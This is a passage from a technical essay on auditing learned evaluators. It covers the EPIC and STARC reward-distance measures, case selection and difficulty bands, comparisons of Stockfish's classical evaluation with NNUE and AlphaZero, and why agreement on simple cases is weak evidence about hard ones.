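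Distances of this type also satisfy the triangle inequality, so the margins of error in the first two premises of the audit argument can be added here too. If, on the same set of cases, the rule has a correlation of 0.98 with the truth and the network has a correlation of 0.98 with the rule, each distance is 0.1. The distance from the network to the truth is then at most 0.2, so their correlation is at least 0.92.

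Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on regret. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the best policies for the reward functions $R_A$ and $R_B$, then using $\pi_B$ when $R_A$ is the true reward loses at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

Here $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the rewards. $K$ is large if either policy often makes transitions that are rare among the test transitions.

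### STARC, and why EPIC can miss a complete reversal

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, accept this limit but argue that it compares the loss with the wrong quantity. A loss of 0.01 is trivial if policies range from 0 to 100, and total if they range from 0 to 0.01. They therefore divide the loss by the gap between the best and worst possible returns. Writing $J_1(\pi)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ under reward function $R_1$, they call a distance $d$ sound if there is some constant $U$ such that, whenever $J_2(\pi_2)\ge J_2(\pi_1)$,

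$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2).$$

If the distance is small, following $R_2$'s preferences loses at most a small fraction of the difference between the best and worst outcomes under $R_1$. This guarantee is similar to that of Barr and colleagues' sound oracles, which never accept incorrect behavior.

EPIC is not sound. The proof starts with a reward function $u$ and its opposite, $-u$. The best policy under one is the worst under the other, so the relative loss is 100%. The proof then adds to both a component $w$ that does not affect any decision in the environment. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 for reaching one and −1 for reaching the other averages to zero, so no policy gains from it. EPIC leaves such a component in place because it does not use the environment's probabilities.

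If $u$ and $w$ both have length 1 and are perpendicular, the two functions can be

$$R_1=\varepsilon u+\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,w,\qquad R_2=-\varepsilon u+\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,w.$$

Their correlation is $1-2\varepsilon^2$, so the EPIC distance is exactly $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ the correlation is 0.9998, but the functions still rank all policies in opposite orders. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the distance approaches zero while the relative loss stays at 100%, so no constant $U$ can work. Gleave and colleagues' limit still holds here, because $w$ keeps the overall size of the rewards at 1 while the range of returns shrinks with $\varepsilon$.

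The 10 balanced positions correspond to $u$, with an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.033, and the 90 decided positions correspond to $w$. Unlike $w$, the decided positions matter in a game, but evaluators can easily agree on them.

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, removes shaping and components like $w$, then rescales what is left to a standard size before measuring the distance. In the example this leaves $u$ and $-u$, which are far apart. Skalse and colleagues prove that every such distance is sound and complete, where complete means that a large distance guarantees that some pair of policies has a large relative loss. EPIC is incomplete as well as unsound. For example, suppose two functions give reward only for one action in one state, and that reward is positive whatever state follows. Both functions rank policies by how often they take that action, but EPIC can still put the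 functions some distance apart.

This precision requires information about the environment. Gleave and colleagues pointed out that no distance can guarantee a loss in every environment, because all policies are equally good in one where the next state is random whatever the agent does. STARC avoids the problem by working with one environment, which the auditor must know or be able to sample. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Details of the calculation mattered more than this difference, and the correlation for EPIC's standard form fell to 0.052 when size was measured another way.

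Some later distances are less strict. One in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) is zero whenever two functions have the same best policies. It would therefore be zero for the two rankings of A, B and C as long as the agent can always reach A.

### What carries over to scores for positions

EPIC and STARC compare reward functions, which score single steps. A chess evaluator estimates how the game will go from a given position, so its score is closer to an expected return. Their standardising formulas therefore don't transfer to chess evaluators. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but adding $\Phi(s)$ to the score of every position can change which move looks best.

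The practice of first working out which differences cannot affect the decision does transfer. For position scores, those differences depend on the search. Minimax uses only the order of the scores, so applying any strictly increasing function to them leaves its choice of move unchanged. The same change can alter the choice of a program that averages scores over simulated lines or rolls of the dice. For example, a certain 0.6 beats an even chance of 0.1 or 0.9, which averages 0.5. Squaring all the scores reverses that preference, because the certain option becomes 0.36 and the gamble averages 0.41. When a program averages scores, only shifting them all by a constant or multiplying them all by a positive constant is sure to preserve its choices.

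An auditor can also remove the part of the score that the moves in a position share. When White is a queen ahead, both evaluators score nearly every legal move near +9, and these high scores dominate the correlation. Subtracting each evaluator's average over the position's legal moves leaves only the differences between moves, which determine the choice of move. For a reward model, the auditor would instead subtract the average score of the answers to each prompt.

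### The set of cases and difficulty bands

Each of these measures averages over a set of cases, and the choice of set can completely change the result. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function, Mirage, to demonstrate this. Their task was to steer a point around a wall to a goal. Mirage matched the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. With test transitions from random movement, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, lower than the 0.036 for a good learned reward function. With transitions from an expert, who never went near the spot, the distance was 0.00005. Only a mixture of random and expert movement revealed the difference, giving a distance of 0.397. A policy trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.5 for one trained on the good learned function.

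Broad coverage of transitions is hard to get. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) give the example of a 10-by-10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. An agent that can only step to a neighbouring square can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's averages also need values for the other transitions, and missing values distort the averages. They propose a distance with additional averaging terms that tolerates such gaps better. They avoid STARC because it requires an estimate of long-run returns, which can take about as much computing as training a policy.

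For language models, which cases matter depends on how the scores are used. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models, reports that accuracy on it predicts usefulness well for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. For training, the result also depends on whether the language model and the reward model come from the same family. Shang and colleagues offer a partial explanation, based on a simplified mathematical model of training. In that model, a wrong score for an answer that the language model hardly ever writes has almost no effect. Scoring a mediocre but common answer too low can even help, because it keeps training from settling on that answer. When they adjusted ranking accuracy for such effects, the new versions usually predicted training results better, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

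The simplest protection against a misleading average is to split the cases into bands of difficulty and report each one separately. For the 100 positions above, the report would look like this:

| Band | Positions | Correlation | Same side favoured | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided | 90 | 1.00 | 100% | 0 pawns |
| Balanced | 10 | −1.00 | 0% | 1 pawn |
| All | 100 | 0.998 | 90% | 0.1 pawns |

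The auditor should define the bands by an adjudicator's score rather than the rule's own. If the rule wrongly scores a level position at +5, its own score would put that position in the decided band, where errors are not expected. Even with an adjudicator's score, balance is only a proxy for difficulty. A bare king against a bare king is balanced but easy to evaluate, while a position with a sound rook sacrifice may be decided in favour of the side that is behind on piece count. Where the adjudicator is reliable enough, the auditor can instead define the bands by the size of the rule's error.

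Correlations within a band also need careful interpretation, because they fall when the scores cover a narrower range. Suppose the network's score is the rule's score plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 pawns. If the rule's scores have a standard deviation of 3 pawns, the correlation is 0.995. In a band where the rule's scores have a standard deviation of only 0.3 pawns, the correlation is 0.71, although the typical difference between the evaluators is the same. The average difference or the regret should therefore be reported with the correlation.

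Finally, each band needs enough positions. With 10, the standard error of the share on which the evaluators agree can be as high as 16 percentage points, and with 100 it is at most 5. Recorded games may contain few of the positions the auditor most wants to test, so the auditor often has to collect extra ones and then weight the bands by their real frequency when calculating overall agreement.

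## Stockfish's written evaluation compared with neural networks

Two groups have compared Stockfish's classical evaluation, a written formula, with a neural network in detail. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Aðalsteinn Pálsson and Yngvi Björnsson of Reykjavík University tried to predict a network's scores from the terms of the formula and found considerable disagreement. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind and Google Brain, tried to predict the formula's score from the numbers inside a network and found a surprising amount of agreement.

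### Predicting NNUE's scores from the written terms

Stockfish 14.1 contained both the classical evaluation and NNUE, so Pálsson and Björnsson could score the same positions with each, without search. They drew 100,000 positions at random from a dataset generated by Leela Chess Zero. For each position they recorded the 13 terms of the classical evaluation, its total, and NNUE's score.

The first regression used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. With the pawn set to 1, both evaluators gave the other pieces roughly their textbook values. The classical evaluator's values were slightly higher than the textbook's, especially for the queen, and NNUE's were slightly lower.

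They then fitted NNUE's score $y$ with a weighted sum of all 13 classical terms $c_i$:

$$\hat y=b+\sum_{i=1}^{13} w_i c_i.$$

A weighted sum of the classical evaluation's terms fits that evaluation perfectly, because its total is the sum of those terms with every weight at 1. For NNUE, even the best weights explained less than 50% of the variance. Pálsson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), gives the figure as approximately 50%.

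The fit may be poor because NNUE responds to features that the terms leave out, or because it combines features in a way that a sum cannot express. A curved relation between the two scales would also lower $r^2$. Different weights on the same terms, such as half the classical weight for mobility, alone can't explain the poor fit, because the regression could choose a new weight for every term.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

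To find out which terms mattered most, Pálsson and Björnsson estimated Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among its contributors. Credit is hard to divide because the terms overlap. A side with more pieces usually has more mobility too, so each term's credit depends on which one enters the regression first.

Suppose that material alone explains 50% of the variance, mobility alone explains 20%, and the two together explain 60%. If material enters first, it gets 50 points and mobility adds 10. If mobility enters first, it gets 20 and material adds 40. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which gives 45 points to material and 15 to mobility, 60 in total. For $n$ terms, with $v(S)$ for the $r^2$ of a regression that uses only the terms in the set $S$, the value of term $i$ is

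$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the terms in $S$ come before $i$. Thirteen terms can enter in about 6.2 billion orders, so Pálsson and Björnsson used a random sample of them. Their results were as follows, with the column totals added:

| Term | What it scores | NNUE | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|
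| Material | Pieces, by type and location | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | Endgames that are hard to win | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | Pawns with a chance to promote | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | Combinations such as a pair of bishops | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | Safe squares that pieces can move to | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | Pawn shelter, weak squares, possible attackers | 0.019 | 0.086 |
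| Threats | For example, attacks on weak squares | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Rooks | Placement, such as on an open file | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Bishops | Placement, such as on a central outpost | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Space | Secure squares in the centre | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Pawns | Weaknesses such as isolated or doubled pawns | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Knights | Placement, such as on a central outpost | 0.001 | 0.001 |
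| Queens | Placement, such as on an open file | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| **Total** | | **0.749** | **1.000** |

Shapley values of this kind add up to the $r^2$ of the full regression. The classical column sums to 1.000, as expected, but the NNUE column sums to 0.749, which is inconsistent with an $r^2$ below 0.5. The paper does not explain the difference. A weighted sum of the written terms probably leaves between a quarter and a little over half of the variance in NNUE's scores unexplained.

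The unequal totals also affect comparisons within a row. Material accounts for about the same part of what the terms explain in both evaluations, with 55% of NNUE's total (0.412) and 57% of the classical total. NNUE's lower piece values are therefore better evidence for Pálsson and Björnsson's conclusion that NNUE puts less weight on material than the classical evaluation does. King safety differs in both raw value and share, with 2.5% of NNUE's total against 8.6% of the classical one. Winnable has a larger share for NNUE, 25% against 15%.

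A large Shapley value does not imply a large weight. In the regression, Winnable had a lower weight for NNUE than in the classical formula, although its Shapley value was higher. Halving every term's contribution to the classical total would halve all the weights but leave the Shapley values unchanged, because each term would still account for the same share of the variation.

### Positions where the two evaluators favour opposite sides

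None of these figures shows which evaluator is right when they differ. Pálsson and Björnsson therefore inspected by hand the positions in which the two evaluators gave a clear advantage to opposite sides. They found recurring themes, including forks (one piece attacking two others at once), mating attacks and pawns about to promote. They judged that NNUE evaluated such threats better, some of which take several moves to carry out.

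Pálsson reproduces four of the positions. In the first, White has a rook, a knight and four pawns against two rooks and five pawns, so Black leads by 15 points to 12 in material. But White's knight can move to f6, giving check and attacking a rook. After Black moves the king, the knight takes the rook, and White leads by 12 to 10. NNUE favoured White without searching, but the classical evaluation did not.

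The second position has only the kings, two white pawns and one black pawn. White is a pawn ahead, but Black is to move and wins because the black pawn promotes with check. NNUE again favoured the winning side.

The other two positions concern king safety. In both, the side attacking the enemy king is behind in material, with Black two pawns down in one position and White three pawns down in the other. The classical evaluation favoured the attacker both times, with king safety as the most important term in its score. NNUE slightly favoured the defender, which Pálsson calls correct.

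In the fork and promotion positions, the piece count favours the wrong side, so a network that only counted pieces would have misjudged them. The classical evaluation did misjudge them, but it relies on search to find such threats, and its static score is not meant to be reliable in these positions.

In both king-safety positions, the piece count also favours the defender, so a network that had learned nothing about attacks on the king would have favoured the same side as NNUE. Better evidence would come from positions where a sound attack outweighs the attacker's missing material and NNUE favours the attacker. The mating attacks that Pálsson and Björnsson mention may include such positions, but they do not report how many positions they inspected or how often each evaluator was right. They also judged the positions themselves, although a tablebase could have settled the five-piece pawn ending.

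### Reading Stockfish's score from AlphaZero's activations

McGrath and colleagues began with the activations of AlphaZero's network, which are the 16,384 numbers that each of its 20 successive layers produces for a position. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from one layer's activations. If it succeeds on positions it did not see in training, the layer must contain information about that quantity.

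The quantities included the total score from Stockfish 8, an older version with only the written evaluation, and the terms that make up that score. They also included 116 simpler concepts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. The positions came from 100,000 randomly chosen games in a database of human play. For the Stockfish score, the group trained each probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on another 30,000.

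The probe for a numerical concept was a weighted sum of the activations. If $z_n$ is the list of activations for position $n$ and $c_n$ is Stockfish's score for it, training chose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(w^\top z_n+b-c_n\big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|+\lambda|b|.$$

The first part is the squared error. The other two penalize the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The resulting probe is sparse, meaning it uses only a small fraction of the activations. McGrath and colleagues wanted a simple probe because a powerful one might compute Stockfish's score directly from the positions of the pieces, and its success would then reveal little about AlphaZero.

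They added two controls. First, they trained the same kind of probe on the network's input, which is little more than a list of where each piece stands. If a concept is as easy to predict from the input as from a later layer, the network has not made it easier to predict. Second, they trained probes to predict random numbers. With 16,384 activations, a probe might separate almost any set of points, and random targets show how much of its success comes only from having that many activations.

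The comparison with the input concerns how accessible the information is, because the full board already determines Stockfish's score and a network cannot add information about a position that the input lacks. McGrath and colleagues give the example of an encrypted image, which contains the same information as the original but is much harder to use. The network's layers can put the information into a form that a simple probe can read.

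Once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps, the probe predicted Stockfish's total score with an $r^2$ above 0.75 from the tenth layer on. Accuracy was very low at first, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000 of the million training steps. The group used the same positions and procedure throughout, so the improvement must have come from changes in the network, which was trained without human games or Stockfish scores.

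The probe did relatively poorly on Stockfish's threats term but well on specific threats, such as whether the opponent could give checkmate. The term depends on both which threats are present and how heavily Stockfish weights each one, so AlphaZero may have detected the same threats but weighted them differently. The probe's accuracy for threats and for imbalance peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this information in intermediate steps and then discards it or stores it in a more complicated form.

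### The twelve positions with a queen to capture

McGrath and colleagues also checked whether the largest errors had anything in common. They took the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network, calculated the squared residual for each test position, and kept the positions with residuals above the 99.95th percentile, about 15 of the 30,000.

In 12 of these positions, the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Many of the positions were halfway through a queen exchange, where a static formula shows a lead that the next move cancels. The prediction from AlphaZero's activations partly accounted for White's recapture.

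McGrath and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in how the two programs search. Stockfish plays out an exchange in its quiescence search before it relies on the formula. AlphaZero's search can stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the next capture. Stockfish would therefore not rely on the formula in the 12 positions.

The group tried this combination of concept, layer and training stage first, so they did not choose it for its striking result. They warn that many residuals probably reflect only an inaccurate probe. The predicted score is also separate from AlphaZero's own value for the position, which the test did not use. The 12 positions show that information about the capture was present at layer 10, but not how much it affected the final value.

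### Information that a network contains but may not use

The two $r^2$ figures measure different things. A network's last layer could hold two unrelated numbers, the network's own output score and Stockfish's score, with the second having no effect on the output. A probe on this layer would recover Stockfish's score with an $r^2$ of 1, while a regression of the network's output on Stockfish's score would have an $r^2$ of 0. Conversely, a network could match Stockfish's total in every position without containing anything that a linear probe could identify as a single term, such as king safety.

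In AlphaZero, probes could recover a simple piece count for either player from every layer, including the input, and at every stage of training. This result is not evidence of learning, because even an untrained network, which has not yet learned that pieces have value, passes the count along from its input.

To study what affects the output, McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's value from six Stockfish terms, a regression in the same direction as Pálsson and Björnsson's, with a curve that keeps the prediction between −1 and +1. Material began to matter after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. Space gained a small weight late in training, and imbalance contributed almost nothing.

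This brings the comparison closer to what the network does, but it still shows only a correlation, because the network might respond to something that usually accompanies king safety in real games. The natural test would be to change one concept and keep everything else fixed, but this is often impossible in chess. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that cannot move because it shields its king from check. Removing the queen to eliminate the chance of capturing it also leaves the king in check and changes many other features.

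In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson trained several copies of Stockfish 15.1's network, hiding one concept from each by removing every training position that contained it. Each modified network then played 9,000 games against a network trained on the full data. They used the loss in Elo to measure the concept's importance.

| Concept removed from the training data | Elo lost |
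|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The margins of error were 3 to 4 Elo points. The researchers had designed the last concept to be irrelevant, and its effect was indistinguishable from zero.

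Pálsson and Björnsson then probed the ordinary network for the same six concepts. The correlation between a probe's accuracy and the Elo loss was 0.69 for a linear probe, 0.68 for one made of decision trees and 0.73 for a small neural network. Probing accuracy was almost the same for the pair of bishops and the pair of knights, although losing the first lowered Elo by about twice as much. They call the correlation moderate, which may overstate it, because with only six concepts a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level.

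Another measure tracked the Elo loss more closely. Pálsson and Björnsson subtracted the probe's accuracy on the network that had never seen a concept from its accuracy on the ordinary network. This drop had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.92 with the Elo loss. However, the method requires retraining the network for every concept, which an outside auditor can seldom do. It also measures the value of a set of training positions, which may teach the network other things besides the hidden concept. To check for this, they estimated each network's piece values. The effects were mostly as expected. For example, the network that had never seen a one-sided pair of bishops undervalued the second bishop.

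Probes can also miss information that is present. In the same paper, Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the position from them. As training went on, a linear probe became worse at telling from the 32 numbers whether White had a queen. Yet the reconstructions, which were made from those numbers alone, showed more and more reliably whether the queen was there. The accuracy of a probe made from a small neural network reflected this improvement much better. Low accuracy with a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a concept.

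### King safety

King safety is the hardest case to interpret. NNUE's scores depend little on the classical term, which has a Shapley value of 0.019. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* probed NNUE's first hidden layer and found that king safety and threats were among the terms the layer matched least well. Agreement was somewhat better early in the game and rose again in endings with five to eight pieces.

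At least three explanations are possible. NNUE may be poor at judging danger to the king, the written term may be a crude measure of that danger, or NNUE may contain something close to the written term in a form that linear methods cannot detect. The Shapley value and the probing results fit all three.

Pálsson and Björnsson chose the second explanation. They argue that NNUE must account well for king safety, since it correctly evaluates attacks in the positions they inspected, and that it measures king safety more effectively than the classical term. On closer inspection, the classical term often seemed to exaggerate the danger when a queen or rook could attack the king immediately.

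The inspection is the only part of their evidence that bears directly on which evaluator was right, and how they chose positions may have affected the result. Pálsson describes looking for disagreements in which the classical score came mainly from king safety. Any imperfect measure tends to be too high in the cases where it is highest. Even if the king-safety term's errors averaged out, this search would find mostly positions where the term overestimated the danger, and few where it failed to detect an attack, whether or not NNUE detected it.

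NNUE's greater playing strength makes the first explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because a network can gain enough from better judgement of passed pawns and forks to outweigh a weakness in judging attacks.

AlphaZero's training gives some indirect support to the idea that the written term is crude. Before seeing the numerical results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied samples of 100 games between versions from different stages of training. He thought the 32,000-step version overestimated its own attacks and underestimated those of the 64,000-step version. In his view, the 128,000-step version predicted much better which attacks would succeed, and could accept sacrificed material and defend it.

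At about 32,000 training steps, AlphaZero's value had already begun to follow Stockfish's king-safety term, although by Kramnik's account AlphaZero still judged attacks poorly. Some agreement with the term was therefore possible without good judgement of attacks. But Kramnik was describing whole games played with search, so his comments do not directly test the network's scores.

A more direct test would be to choose positions with a possible attack on the king without looking at either evaluator's score, then compare both scores with the result of a deep search. The test should include positions where the attacker is behind in material but still wins, because a plain piece count would get those wrong. Pálsson also raises the possibility of rewriting the classical king-safety term to behave more like the network. If the classical engine then won more games, the original term was probably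 at fault. Stockfish has since removed the classical evaluation, so this experiment would have to use an older version.

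## Why agreement on simple cases says little about hard ones

In the fork and promotion positions that Pálsson reproduces, a plain piece count favours the wrong side. People want to rely on a network in these positions, but an audit that satisfies premise 1 has to leave them out and rely on premise 4 instead. Relying on premise 4 is risky because bad evaluators usually do well on simple cases too.

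### How much an agreement is worth

Suppose a network is either reliable, meaning that it stays accurate on hard cases, or unreliable. By Bayes' rule, each test result multiplies the odds that it is reliable by

$$\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{reliable})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{unreliable})}.$$

Suppose a reliable network agrees with the rule on 99% of simple cases and an unreliable one on 98%. The rates are close because many different ways of evaluating a position give the right answer when one side is a rook ahead and everything else is level. Each agreement multiplies the odds that the network is reliable by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, so 100 agreements in a row multiply them by about 2.8. Suppose also that an adjudicator supplies the answers to ten hard cases, and that a reliable network gets 90% of such cases right and an unreliable one 50%. Ten right answers multiply the odds by (0.9/0.5)¹⁰,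 or about 357. If an auditor starts with even odds, the 100 simple cases alone raise the probability that the network is reliable to 73%, and the ten hard cases alone raise it to 99.7%.

Both factors assume a perfect result, which even a reliable network would achieve only a little over a third of the time. If the network agrees on 99 of 100 simple cases, the factor is 1.4. If it gets nine of ten hard cases right, the factor is 40. When evidence is measured by the logarithm of the factor and averaged over the results a reliable network might produce, one hard case provides about as much evidence as 118 simple ones.

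More simple cases can replace hard ones only if the auditor knows what agreement rate to expect from a reliable network. On these figures, 1,180 simple cases would replace the ten hard ones, and they would be easy to run because the rule is fast and needs no adjudicator. But that calculation treats 99% and 98% as known, and in practice nobody knows the expected rate. It depends on how the auditor chose the positions and set the threshold for agreement, and on how often the rule itself is wrong. With a million cases, the auditor could measure a network's agreement rate to about a hundredth of a percentage point and still not know whether 98.6% was good or bad. A network that copied the rule's mistakes would even agree with it more often than one that avoided them.

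Averages over mixed sets have the same problem. In the example of 90 decided positions and 10 balanced ones, the decided positions produced almost all of the correlation.

### Why the chosen move tends to be an overrated one

So far, the auditor and the program have encountered the same kinds of cases. But when a program uses an evaluator to choose moves, the errors it encounters are not a random sample of the evaluator's errors.

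Suppose a player has 30 legal moves, all equally good. The evaluator's score for each is the true value plus an independent error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. On average the evaluator is exactly right. The program plays the move with the highest score, and since the true values are equal, that is the move with the largest error. For *n* moves, the expected size of the largest error is

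$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution. For 30 moves this comes to 2.04σ. If σ is 0.3 pawns, the score of the chosen move is too high by about 0.6 pawns on average, although an auditor who tested moves at random would find an average error of zero.

In this example the overrating does no harm, because any other move would have been just as good. It becomes harmful when bad moves can have large errors. Suppose the evaluator is accurate on 99% of moves and overrates the remaining 1% so badly that they outscore everything else. With 30 moves to choose from, the chance that at least one is overrated is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%, and whenever that happens the program plays an overrated move. With an error rate of 2%, the chance is 45%. The difference between 99% and 98% accuracy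 can therefore matter a great deal in play, even though it was almost useless as evidence.

Real errors are less independent than this. A network that misjudges a pawn structure will misjudge it after nearly every move, and an error that all the moves share cannot affect the choice between them. If half the variance is shared, the average overrating falls from 2.04σ to 1.44σ. The result also changes when the search looks further ahead. If Black has 30 equally good replies to each of White's moves, minimax gives each White move the lowest of 30 scores, and the score of the move White chooses is about 1.2σ too low. The direction of the bias depends on the depth of the search, but the score that decides the move still comes from the tail of the error distribution. Silver and colleagues had this problem in mind when they argued for averaging over simulated lines.

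Search also removes many errors. If a position looks good only because the evaluation does not account for a capture, searching one move further reveals the capture. The remaining errors are those that the next several moves do not expose, and testing on simple positions is unlikely to find many of them.

Stockfish's developers have made use of the search's tendency to select extreme scores. Nicolet (2023), in *Dev Builds » 20230903-0728*, describes a program on Lichess that evaluated positions only by counting pieces, and reports that adding a little random noise to its scores made it about 200 Elo stronger. He calls the idea "stochastic mobility". The largest of 30 random numbers is usually higher than the largest of 10 (2.04σ against 1.54σ on average, for normal noise), so with noisy scores the search prefers positions in which its own side has many moves and the opponent has few. The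 errors therefore make the program favor mobility, one of Shannon's terms, even though its piece count doesn't measure it.

Training can also select overrated candidates. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) trained a backgammon network by hill-climbing. They began with a champion whose weights were all zero. In each generation they added random noise to the champion's weights to make a challenger, had the two play a few games, and at first replaced the champion whenever the challenger won more than half. The networks improved quickly and then "sank into mediocrity". Backgammon involves so much luck that a worse challenger often won. They named this the Buster Douglas effect, after a boxer who held the world heavyweight title for nine months in 1990.

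Their remedies were to play games in pairs with the same dice and the sides reversed, to move the champion's weights only 5% of the way towards a winning challenger's, and to require clearer victories. The challenger first had to win three games out of four, later five out of six, and finally seven out of eight. If the games were independent, a challenger that wins only 45% of its games against the champion would pass these tests 24%, 7% and 2% of the time.

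Test results can mislead in a similar way. In *GP-Gammon*, Azaria and Sipper evolved backgammon programs and tested them against the public evaluator Pubeval. Some of their strategies won more than 65% of the time over 50 games, but only 40% to 45% over 1,000 games. With 50 games the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the best short results will mostly be the luckiest ones. For this reason, they cited another group's average of 51.2% rather than its best figure of 56%, which was a peak from one training run measured over 50 games.

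Some training methods correct the evaluation errors they select for. When AlphaZero plays an overrated move against itself, it tends to lose, and training on that result lowers the network's scores for similar positions. The rules of the game determine who won, so the network's errors cannot affect how the game is scored. Training a language model against a fixed verifier does not correct the verifier's errors in this way.

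### Positions that Stockfish left to the written formula

For about three years, Stockfish contained both its classical evaluation and NNUE, and its developers had to decide which one should score each position. They tested nearly every decision over tens of thousands of games, so their decisions are unusually good evidence about where a written rule is good enough.

NNUE entered Stockfish on 6 August 2020. On the same day, MJZ1977 (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946*, proposed using it only when material was fairly balanced and leaving other positions to the classical formula. This would save time because the formula was faster on most computers, especially in unbalanced positions, where it could stop early. In two tests of about 3,200 games each, this hybrid beat the version that used NNUE everywhere by 560 wins to 400 and by 287 to 183, or about 18 and 11 Elo. *Stockfish NNUE*, a page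 from a chess programming wiki, puts the gain at 20 Elo and up to 10% in speed. These Elo figures are probably somewhat high, since Stockfish's tests stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and a lucky streak can end one early.

Three days later, Vizvezdenec (2020) adjusted this border in *Dev Builds » 20200809-1926*, arguing that positions with more pawns are usually harder to evaluate. The change made the engine use NNUE more often with more than three pawns and the formula more often with fewer than three.

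Another change dealt with fortresses, which are defensive set-ups that a stronger army cannot break. A side that is a rook behind may be able to draw this way. The formula still gave the other side a large lead, and the engine moved its pieces back and forth without making progress. Next Chess Move's *Use NNUE more for fortresses* records the solution, in which the engine used NNUE for more unbalanced positions as the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move rose. Next Chess Move's *Do not use lazy evaluation inside NNUE* describes a later change that raised the basic threshold from 682 to 800 internal units, which left the formula with even fewer positions. The developers judged that better evaluation made up for the lost speed.

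These corrections all came from information outside the material count. The developers needed the number of pawns, the course of the game and the results of test matches to find out where material was reliable.

By the summer of 2023, the formula scored only positions where one side's material advantage had nearly decided the game, and the developers deleted it. It made up roughly a quarter of the engine's code. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lost between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo, according to Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. The developers had kept the code unchanged through five releases, hoping it would suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but it had done neither. They still thought it was probably the best evaluation of its kind.

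As an evaluator for the whole game, however, the formula was about 250 Elo weaker than NNUE, according to the developers' wiki, quoted in Lichess' *SF wiki exploration*. With that gap, the weaker side would score about 19% of the points. The gap was about 90 Elo in 2020 and grew because the networks improved while the formula did not change.

The figures of 2 and 250 Elo measure different things. The 2 Elo is what the engine lost when it had to use a slower evaluator in nearly decided positions. It does not show that the formula was accurate there, and the developers themselves wrote that the formula's speed outweighed its inaccuracies. An error of two pawns rarely changes the move when White is a queen and a rook ahead, but it usually would in a balanced position. For balanced positions, the developers had no written rule good enough to check NNUE against, and they trusted it because it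 won games.

### A network trained only on simple positions

In September 2023 Nicolet brought back a written rule in a cruder form, again for speed. It was a pure piece count, which replaced NNUE when one side had a large lead in material. To prevent what he called "the most obvious blunders", he made the engine use the count less readily in lines where the pieces were only moving back and forth, and when the position on the board already had unequal material or a winning score for one side. With these restrictions, the count scored about 2% of the positions at the ends of the search.

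In January 2024 the developers gave these positions to a second, smaller network. They now used the piece count only to choose between the networks. If the count showed a large lead, the small network scored the position, and otherwise the big one did. *Dual NNUE-new leaf in Stockfish dev* (bmp1974, 2024) reproduces the notes of the developer Linmiao Xu, who trained the small network only on positions where the count favored one side by more than 1,000 internal units.

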